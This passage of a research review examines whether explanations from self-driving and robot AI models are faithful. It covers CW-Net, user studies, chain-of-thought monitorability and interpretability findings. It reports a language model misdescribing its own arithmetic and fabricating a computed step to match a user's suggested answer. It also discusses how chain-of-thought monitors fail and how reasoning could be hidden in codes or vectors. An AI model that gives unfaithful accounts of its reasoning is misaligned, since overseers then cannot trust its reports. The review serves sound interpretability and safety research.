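Zhang and colleagues also conclude that people can't reliably detect invented facts in explanations. The odds that participants flagged an explanation were 1.6 times as high when it contained an invented fact. But based on the published standard error, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 10, so the study doesn't rule out that people are fairly good at detecting them.

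A separate model that observed the agents wrote these explanations. Because the agents followed simple hand-written rules, their true strategy was known, but a VLA model writing its own rationale could give different results.

### Concepts that feed into a car's decision

Kenny, Tomov and Shah (2024) introduced CW-Net (concept-wrapper network) to explain a neural planner through concepts that people recognise. The work, by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the robotaxi company Motional, appeared in Nature on 2 September 2026 as *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*. A mental model is a person's idea of how the car works and what it will do.

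CW-Net sits in the middle of an existing planner. The planner compresses data from the cameras and laser sensors into an internal summary of the scene, which CW-Net converts into scores for concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, CW-Net learned to do this from 130 million labelled driving scenes. The planner's final stage uses the scores to rate possible trajectories, and a screen shows the same scores to the person in the car.

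This is close to the form π(a | z) π(z | o), with no direct path from the scene to the action. The planner chooses from a set of possible trajectories, so the concepts don't have to supply every detail. In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Tomov (2026) reports that driving performance differed from leading planners' by less than 1%. He calls the explanations causally faithful and contrasts them with natural-language explanations, which may be easy to understand but inaccurate.

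The design rules out the simplest kind of bypass, but a planner could still use small differences between the numerical concept scores to pass on information that has little to do with the concepts' names. The scores can also be wrong about the road. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* notes that the published validation results include errors in recognising concepts. A high score for "approaching stopped vehicle" can therefore faithfully explain why the car braked even when the road ahead is empty.

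In one test with a real car, an experimental planner kept stopping near a traffic cone. The safety driver, who takes over if something goes wrong, blamed the cone, but the car still stopped after the researchers took it away. The screen showed a high score for "approaching stopped vehicle". There was no stopped vehicle, so the explanation wasn't grounded, but it pointed to the actual fault.

In another test, the car repeatedly stopped for a cyclist, and the safety driver assumed that the planner had taken the cyclist into account. But the score for "close to cyclist" was low. The car's perception system had detected the cyclist, but the engineers hadn't set up the experimental planner to receive that information. The planner's trajectories would have led to a collision, and a backup braking system had stopped the car each time. The safety driver became more careful around cyclists after seeing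 the low score, before anyone had worked out the full cause.

CW-Net has an advantage over a written rationale because it scores every concept on a fixed list, so readers can learn something even from a low score for "close to cyclist". If a rationale doesn't mention the cyclist, readers can't tell whether the model failed to take the cyclist into account or considered something else more important. But CW-Net can't report anything that isn't on its list.

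These road tests are individual cases, so the team also ran online studies. One included nine experts from Motional and 30 non-experts. Another, with 99 participants in the analysis, compared concept explanations with information about speed and steering. Concept explanations improved people's predictions of the car's behaviour, including during surprising events. MIT News calls the improvement significant but doesn't say how large it was.

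The 99 participants saw recordings of a car driven by a person on public roads. If they had to predict the car's movements, the concepts may have helped by describing the traffic, since the planner wasn't choosing those movements. A fair test of faithfulness would add a third group, given an equally detailed description of the scene from a model with no connection to the planner. If that group predicted just as well, the causal link between concepts and decisions wouldn't explain the benefit.

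The Rundown also reports that drivers needed time to interpret the on-screen probabilities, and that nobody has established whether CW-Net prevents crashes. The team tested CW-Net with one type of planner and in a limited set of situations.

### Helping non-experts repair a robot

In *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021) tested which explanations help people find and fix the fault when a household robot stops working. A simulated robot had to move an object, such as a milk carton, from a dining table to a kitchen counter. It could fail for six reasons, some visible, such as an object out of reach, and some internal, such as a faulty controller.

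The researchers analysed the answers of 70 people recruited online, after excluding ten who had made no mistakes without help. Each person first diagnosed six robot failures without an explanation and chose a fix for each. They then did the same for twelve more failures, with one of four types of explanation or none. If an object was hidden behind another, for example, the simplest explanation was only that the robot couldn't find it. The fullest also included that the robot had finished scanning and that something was hiding the object.

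Explanations that gave the cause of a failure improved people's diagnosis more than those that gave only the failed action. Adding the robot's last successful step also seemed to help. The fullest explanations were particularly useful for diagnosing internal faults, which people couldn't see in the images.

The improvement in diagnosis is partly a result of the test's design, because the best explanations stated the cause that participants then had to identify. Choosing a fix was more demanding, and the evidence that explanations helped with it was weaker. People who received the fullest explanations chose better fixes than people who received none, but the overall effect of giving causes fell just short of statistical significance.

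In a second study with 41 people, a neural network wrote the explanations for failures in an office it hadn't trained on. People diagnosed faults better with these explanations than with none, and about as well as with the researchers' own, though groups of 12 to 15 people are too small to show that the two kinds are equally good. The improvement in choosing a fix again fell just short of statistical significance.

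Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration*, had people fill a shelf with a robot and help it when it failed. Whether people resolved a failure depended on the type of failure and how detailed the explanation was. Their satisfaction also depended on what the robot had explained in earlier rounds, so they could rate the same explanation differently at different times.

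Explanations can also change who gets the blame. In *REX* (2024), a robot couldn't carry out a request as given, so it did something else and explained why. Participants often blamed outside causes, such as a user who had given too little information, and one commented, "Clearly, the fault was not on the robot." They may have been right in these scenarios, but an unfaithful explanation could persuade people just as easily when the robot was at fault, leading them to try to fix the wrong thing.

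### How an unfaithful rationale could earn trust

Suppose the Motional car had used a language model to write rationales. Its perception system had detected the cyclist, so the model could easily have written "stop for the cyclist". This rationale would have been grounded, because there was a cyclist, and consistent with the action, because the car stopped. The safety driver would probably have liked it and trusted the planner more, even though the planner had no information about cyclists and only the backup system was preventing a collision.

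The driver's predictions would have been right for a while, since the car would have stopped for the next cyclist as the driver expected. The false belief would have mattered only when the backup system braked too late or didn't cover the situation in which a cyclist appeared. A prediction test that used only routine scenes would therefore miss the false belief.

Experiments with text-based language models show how an explanation can persuade people. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave five groups of 25 people difficult science and mathematics problems with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. The participants knew some of the subject but could seldom solve the problems themselves. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each answer they judged correctly. The last column shows how often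 they found the text helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer.

| Text with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | Found the text helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4% | 54.2% | – |
| R1's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

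People found the arguments for the answer the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached it, and R1's own reasoning the least helpful, even though a different model had written the arguments afterwards. R1's reasoning may not be faithful either, but it at least came from the model that gave the answer.

Palod and colleagues conclude that both kinds of text persuade people without informing them. Their figures support this better for the one-sided arguments than for R1's reasoning, which made people accept more correct answers but no more wrong ones. Arguments for and against helped people most in rejecting wrong answers, but this advantage could easily be due to chance. Each percentage is based on about 100 judgements, so the same is true of any difference smaller than about 14 points.

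They also cite a study by Sharma and colleagues in which people who saw one explanation at a time rated unfaithful explanations as no less trustworthy than genuine ones. That study measured ratings, while Zhang and colleagues measured predictions but used explanations from an outside model. No published study appears to have given people equally fluent faithful and unfaithful rationales from a robot or driving policy and measured both trust and prediction.

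*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses a design that researchers could adapt to driving models. Participants see a language model's answer to one question and guess its answer to a related one, first without an explanation and then with one. They are told to guess what the model will answer even if they think it is wrong. With a driving model, the rationale would have to come from a different scene than the one people predict. A rationale like "Slow down for the pedestrian" states the next manoeuvre, so a reader could predict it without learning anything about how the model reacts to pedestrians.

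### Passengers, safety drivers, engineers and investigators

Robotaxi passengers usually can't take the wheel, so they mainly need to know what the car is about to do and whether to worry. A short, grounded rationale that matches the car's movements may be enough, even if it isn't faithful. Making passengers comfortable is a legitimate aim, as long as nobody treats their comfort as evidence that the car is safe. Kaufman and colleagues found that people were less comfortable and less willing to rely on the car in situations they considered more dangerous, so passengers may care most about explanations when the model is most likely to get them wrong.

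A safety driver often has only a second or two to decide whether to take over. At 50 km/h the car covers about 14 metres every second, which leaves little time to read a sentence or compare probabilities. Explanations may therefore help most between emergencies, by teaching the driver which situations the car handles badly. The driver in the cyclist test used the low score this way and took more care the next time. A fluent but unfaithful rationale is especially dangerous for a safety driver because it could make them relax in situations the car handles badly.

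Engineers can use even a wrong explanation if they can test it. They can remove a cone, edit a rationale or suppress a feature, then run the system again. For them, an explanation is good if it leads them to the fault in fewer experiments. None of these studies directly measured whether explanations do this, although the cone test is an example of how it could work.

None of these studies included crash investigators, who have to explain a single event that they can't repeat on the road. They would need a record from the computation that controlled the car, with times, sensor data and the trajectories the planner proposed. A rationale generated afterwards could only suggest what to look for. The record would also have to show which system applied the brakes, because in the cyclist test a backup system stopped the car, and even a perfectly faithful account of the planner would have left that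 out.

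## Written rationales and internal features compared

Suppose a model like Alpamayo generates "slow down for the pedestrian" and the car brakes at a crossing. An engineer has that sentence, the camera images and a recording of the network's internal activity, and she can rerun the model. The sentence is much easier to use than the recording, but neither explains the stop without further experiments.

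### Four questions about one stop

To find out which object mattered, an investigator could start with the pedestrian mentioned in the rationale. The evidence would come from erasing the pedestrian from the images and rerunning the model with the same random noise. If the model no longer plans to brake, the pedestrian mattered, regardless of the rationale. Internal features could point to other candidates, such as the brake lights of a car farther ahead, but the investigator would have to suppress each feature to see whether it affected the braking.

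Whether the model used its stated reason is a separate question. One could test this by editing the sentence that gives the reason and comparing the effect with that of a paraphrase. Deleting the sentence is a weaker test because the images alone may lead the model to brake in the same way, as the results for Alpamayo 1.5 suggest.

With access to the internal activity, she could run a more precise version of this test. The rationale reaches Alpamayo's action expert only as stored keys and values. She could replace the keys and values at the word "pedestrian" with those the network computes when "stopped car" appears in the same place, and leave everything else unchanged.

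A written rationale is least helpful for identifying the factors it omits. If it doesn't mention the car's speed, the speed may have been irrelevant or decisive. An investigator can change the speed in the model's input and see whether the plan changes, as Song and colleagues did, but can only test factors she thinks of. Internal features may reveal a factor nobody suspected, provided the tool used to extract them picks it up and someone recognises it.

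She may also want to know what would have changed the action. "Slow down for the pedestrian" implies that the car would not have slowed at an empty crossing, but it doesn't give the distance at which the car would no longer have slowed for the pedestrian. To find that distance, she needs to run a series of simulations, moving the pedestrian a metre farther from the road each time. She can use the rationale and the features only to choose which simulations to try.

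### The Oxford argument

In July 2025, Barez, Wu and colleagues at Oxford and elsewhere argued in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that their field was relying too heavily on written reasoning. They collected 1,000 recent papers about chain of thought and had GPT-4o classify each one from a few relevant passages. In 244 of them (24.4%), researchers had built chain of thought into a model or dataset and presented it as a way to make the system interpretable. The share was higher among papers on autonomous vehicles, at 17 of 27 (63%).

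The count is rough. GPT-4o's instructions began by stating that chain of thought is not interpretable, which could have influenced its answers, and in a check its labels matched human labels on only 83% of the papers. But it rarely counted a paper that the human reader didn't, so the total is probably not inflated. The survey covers how researchers described their models and doesn't test whether those models' reasoning was faithful.

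Barez and colleagues call an explanation faithful only if its steps are sound, the steps affect the answer, and no relevant cause is missing. This is stricter than Jacovi and Goldberg's definition. If a car sped up because of a pedestrian and its rationale gave that reason, the rationale would accurately describe unsound reasoning, so it would not be faithful under Barez and colleagues' definition.

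Their main reason for doubt is that a transformer processes information along many paths at once, while a text gives one step after another, so the text can describe only part of what happened. Different paths can also produce the same answer. In one of their examples, a model still gives 12 as the square root of 144 after someone deletes the step "144 = 12 × 12" from its reasoning. Similarly, if someone deletes a pedestrian from a car's written reasoning, the car can still respond to the pedestrian in its camera images.

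They also give a hypothetical driving example. A car's vision system registers a cyclist but classifies it as a static sign, the rationale is "no obstacles ahead", and engineers look for the fault in the wrong place. The rationale may even be faithful in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, because if the planner treated the cyclist as a sign, it did plan as though nothing was in the way. But the text is ungrounded and omits the misclassification, which the engineers need to know about.

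The paper recommends that developers keep using chain of thought to communicate, but not treat it as sufficient for interpretability without further checks. It also recommends that they test its faithfulness rigorously when people will base decisions on the text, and that researchers develop causal tests that tie explanations to what happens inside the model.

These causal tests require different levels of access to the model. The simplest is to edit or omit steps and see whether the answer changes, as the Uber and KAIST groups did with driving models. With more effort, researchers could train a verifier to distinguish the reasoning a model used from a plausible alternative that it didn't use. Pinocchio resembles such a verifier, but it learned to recognise text that is consistent with the action, whether or not that text influenced the action. The most demanding test is to swap or remove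 the internal activity behind each written step, and nobody appears to have done this with a driving model's rationale. Even text that passes all these tests may leave out other causes, as Barez and colleagues acknowledge.

### Why incomplete text can still be useful

The same month, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) agreed that written reasoning is incomplete but argued that monitoring it is still useful. A monitor here is an automated system that reads the reasoning and flags suspicious behaviour. The paper argues that it can catch problems, especially when a task is too hard for the model to do without writing. Yoshua Bengio is an author of both papers, which conflict less than you might expect from their titles.

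This argument depends on how information moves through a transformer. For each token, information passes upward through the layers, and results from later layers can reach earlier ones only when the model generates a token and takes it as input for the next pass. A 30-layer network can therefore perform at most 30 layer computations in a row before it has to generate a token. With a 40-token rationale, the longest possible chain is about 40 × 30 = 1,200 layer computations. If a task needs a longer chain than the layers allow, the model has to use the text as working memory.

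People can usually read a model's chain of thought, which serves as its working memory, because the model learned from human language, although it could in principle use words as a private code. On easier tasks, a model may still tend to write out its reasoning, which helps a monitor but doesn't guarantee that the reasoning will appear in the text.

Braking for a pedestrian is probably an easy task in this sense, since models that output only trajectories can do it. Alpamayo also has a second kind of working memory because its action expert refines the trajectory step by step, so a long chain of computation can bypass the rationale completely. The argument may apply better to scenes that require several inferences, such as a police officer waving cars through a red light towards a lane that is closed farther on.

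Driving models also differ in how they learn to reason. Korbak and colleagues focus on language models that learn to reason through rewards for their final answers, and warn that grading the reasoning itself may make it less faithful. NVIDIA's training method for Alpamayo grades the reasoning in both fine-tuning and RL.

Monitoring may also become harder as models improve. In October 2026, Anwar and colleagues noted that recent frontier models can do more without writing out their reasoning, although their own results suggest that training can help preserve monitoring. They describe three ways monitoring can fail. The text may omit necessary information, it may contain the information in a form nobody can follow, or the monitor may draw the wrong conclusion from clear text. They consider omission the most serious, because text that adds nothing to the model's input can't help a monitor. A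 car's rationale would have this fault if it mentioned a pedestrian but gave no more information about the car's next move than the camera images do.

### A language model that misdescribed its own arithmetic

Researchers have sometimes compared a language model's account of its method with its internal activity. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59. It answered 95, and when they asked how it got this, it described the usual school method: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens.

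Researchers found two parallel paths inside the network for adding 36 and 59. One estimated the sum. A feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 led to a feature for sums near 92. The other path produced the last digit, using a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. Together, "near 92" and "ends in 5" gave 95. Neither path involved carrying the 1.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. The model learned to add through one process and to explain addition through another, by imitating explanations in its training data. Robot and driving models can develop a similar mismatch, since they learn movements from a human operator and reasons from labels that someone else wrote. But their rationales come before the action and could influence it, whereas Claude gave its explanation after the answer, too late to affect it.

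Another of their experiments is closer to a rationale. Claude had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by five, and the prompt included a person's suggestion that the answer was 4. The model can't calculate this cosine directly. According to the internal analysis, it worked backwards from the suggestion (4 / 5 = 0.8) and wrote 0.8 as though it had computed the cosine. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the model away from 0.8. In an easier problem with the square root of 0.64, the model did compute the root, as its text stated.

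The model wrote 0.8 before it multiplied by five, so this false step may well have affected the final answer. An experimenter who edited the text might then find that the model used its written reasoning, but wouldn't learn where the 0.8 came from. The internal analysis revealed the source, and so did a much simpler test. When the researchers suggested a different answer, the written reasoning changed to arrive at that one. A driving model could similarly choose to brake because the car was already slowing, and then generate a reason to fit.

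These cases were chosen from the method's successes. The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only a small part of the mechanism. It works on an approximate copy of the network, built from 30 million features, and it can't explain why the model attends to one part of a prompt, such as the suggested answer. The researchers also had a clear guess about what they would find, and an engineer investigating an unexplained stop might not have one.

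There appears to be no published equivalent for a robot or driving model. The nearest is *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (October 2026), which traces how changes to an instruction affect the parts of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 that generate movements. The instructions come from a person, so the paper doesn't test whether a robot's own rationale matches its internal activity.

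### How the two methods compare

| | Written rationale | Internal features |
|---|---|---|
| Readability | Anyone can read it | Someone has to name each feature |
| Access | The text, plus control of the model's input to edit it | The weights and internal activity |
| Cost while driving | 70 ms for 40 tokens in Alpamayo-R1 | Very little for a known feature |
| Coverage | One or two reasons | More, but much stays unexplained |
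| Causal test | Replace the words | Suppress or add the feature |

A readable rationale can still mislead. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes automatic scores for legibility (whether a person can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether the reasoning contains everything a person would need to reach the same output). A made-up justification could score well on both, because a complete argument for braking may not be the one the model used. Internal features are harder to read than written rationales. Lindsey and colleagues describe their short feature labels as very rough, and their diagrams take practice to follow.

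Features take a lot of work to find, but once researchers have a direction for "pedestrian", they can check its strength with one short calculation. A rationale needs no such preparation after training, but the model has to generate a new one for each decision. Huang, Man and colleagues (2026) write in *Fast-ThinkAct* that robots and cars usually need to make 1 to 15 decisions per second, while long written reasoning can slow a model to one every ten seconds.

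Specific ideas are easier to test with a written rationale than with internal features. An engineer can insert any sentence into the rationale, such as a false report of a cyclist on the left, but she can add a cyclist feature only if someone has already found one. Either change can put the network into an unfamiliar state. Barez and colleagues warn of this for reworded reasoning, and in one experiment Lindsey and colleagues had to set features to six times their normal strength before the output changed as expected.

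The two methods can also check each other. Korbak and colleagues suggest testing whether the words that most influence a monitor's verdict are also important in the internal analysis. If a car's monitor relied on the word "pedestrian" but the internal activity at that word had no effect on the trajectory, the engineer would know not to trust the verdict.

### Policies that reason without words

Some newer policies reason in vectors that they never turn into text. This saves time, but Korbak and colleagues warn that such models could lose the safety advantage of written reasoning, because they no longer have to put the steps of a long computation into words.

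*Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (Wu, Matsushima and Ota, 2026) argues that language is poorly suited to controlling a robot. A written step such as "put the mug on the table" covers many small movements, so it does little to help the policy choose the next one. Exact positions and motions are also hard to express in words.

Their policy, built on π0.5, generates up to two "thoughts" before each batch of 16 movements and compresses each thought into a code of 128 numbers. During training, a second copy of the policy has to predict the same movements from the same codes:

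loss = policy's error + code penalty + 0.1 × copy's error

The code penalty keeps the codes in a common format. The idea is that a good thought should be useful to another model, just as a good written explanation is useful to another person.

The copy is a weak test of this, though. It is a running average of the policy's own recent weights, so the two are nearly the same network and could share a code that no other model could decode. Both also receive the images and the instruction, so the copy might predict the movements well without using the codes. Wu and colleagues note that better actions don't guarantee that the reasoning is good.

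The policy's actions did improve. On LIBERO-PRO, a harder version of the LIBERO tasks, it averaged 64.0% success, compared with 58.0% for π0.5. With objects in new positions, it averaged 39.3%, compared with 26.8%. It also beat π0.5 on two real robots, completing an average of 69% of the subtasks on one and 75% on the other.

A person can still read a plot of the codes. The researchers reduced the codes to a few dimensions and drew the path they followed as the robot worked. In one test, a robot was reaching for green socks on its left when someone threw them to the right. The path at first resembled those from runs with the socks on the left, then moved towards the pattern for socks on the right. In another test, the codes barely changed while a person threw irrelevant objects into view, but shifted sharply when the green socks appeared.

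An engineer could tell from a plot like this that the policy's internal state had changed, and when. To work out what the change meant, she would have to watch the video, as researchers do when they name a feature. The images may also have changed the codes and the arm's movement separately.

### Turning the vectors back into words

Fast-ThinkAct, a robot policy from NVIDIA, reasons in six vectors, which an optional small language model, the verbaliser, learns to turn into text. A teacher model first learns to write out its reasoning in about 250 tokens, and a student model then learns to use the six vectors instead. Training adjusts the vectors so that the verbaliser assigns a higher probability to the teacher's better reasoning than to its worse reasoning. After the six vectors, the student processes five more tokens that predict points along the gripper's path, and these tokens guide the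 part of the policy that moves the arm.

Fast-ThinkAct, which has 3 billion parameters, reduced the delay by 89.3% compared with ThinkAct, an earlier model with 7 billion parameters that writes out its reasoning. It was also about seven times as fast as a ThinkAct model of the same size.

The robot can work without the verbaliser, and its policy never receives the verbaliser's text. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the verbaliser sometimes produces plausible but inaccurate descriptions, and point out that these don't affect the robot's actions. But this also means that nobody can test the text's influence by editing it, as with the captions from the 2018 system by Kim and colleagues.

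The verbaliser works from vectors the network computes before it acts, so its text may contain real information about the decision. But it is a language model, and it can fill in a likely phrase where the vectors are vague. If a car's vectors encoded only "something ahead, slow down", a verbaliser might write "slow down for the pedestrian" because that sentence was common in its training. The vectors can also contain information that has no effect on the action, such as the colour of the table, which a probe might detect. In Fast-ThinkAct, the tokens that guide the arm can draw on the images directly, so the arm's movements need not depend on the six vectors.

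The predicted path is easier to check than the text because an engineer can draw its five points on the camera image and see whether the gripper follows them. The points show where the arm should go, but not why. The path and the movement could still differ, because the part that moves the arm doesn't use the points. It uses keys and values from earlier layers of the network that predicts them.

Experimenters can also test the vectors directly. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied language models that reason in six vectors, setting one vector at a time to zero. On school mathematics problems, this changed several models' answers in 10 to 20% of cases or more. On common-sense questions, the rate was mostly below 10%. Setting a vector to zero removes a step, but to insert the equivalent of "the road is clear", an experimenter first has to find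 the vector with that meaning.

Li and colleagues also found that an early vector often influenced a late one directly, whereas in written reasoning each step mainly influenced the next. If a verbaliser turned such vectors into an orderly series of sentences, the reasoning would look more step-by-step than it was.

An experimenter could check a decoded sentence by adjusting a driving model's vectors until the verbaliser's output changed from "slow down for the pedestrian" to "the road is clear", then seeing whether the model still planned to brake. If it did, either the verbaliser had decoded the vectors incorrectly or the planner wasn't using them. In both cases, the original sentence would be a poor explanation of the braking.
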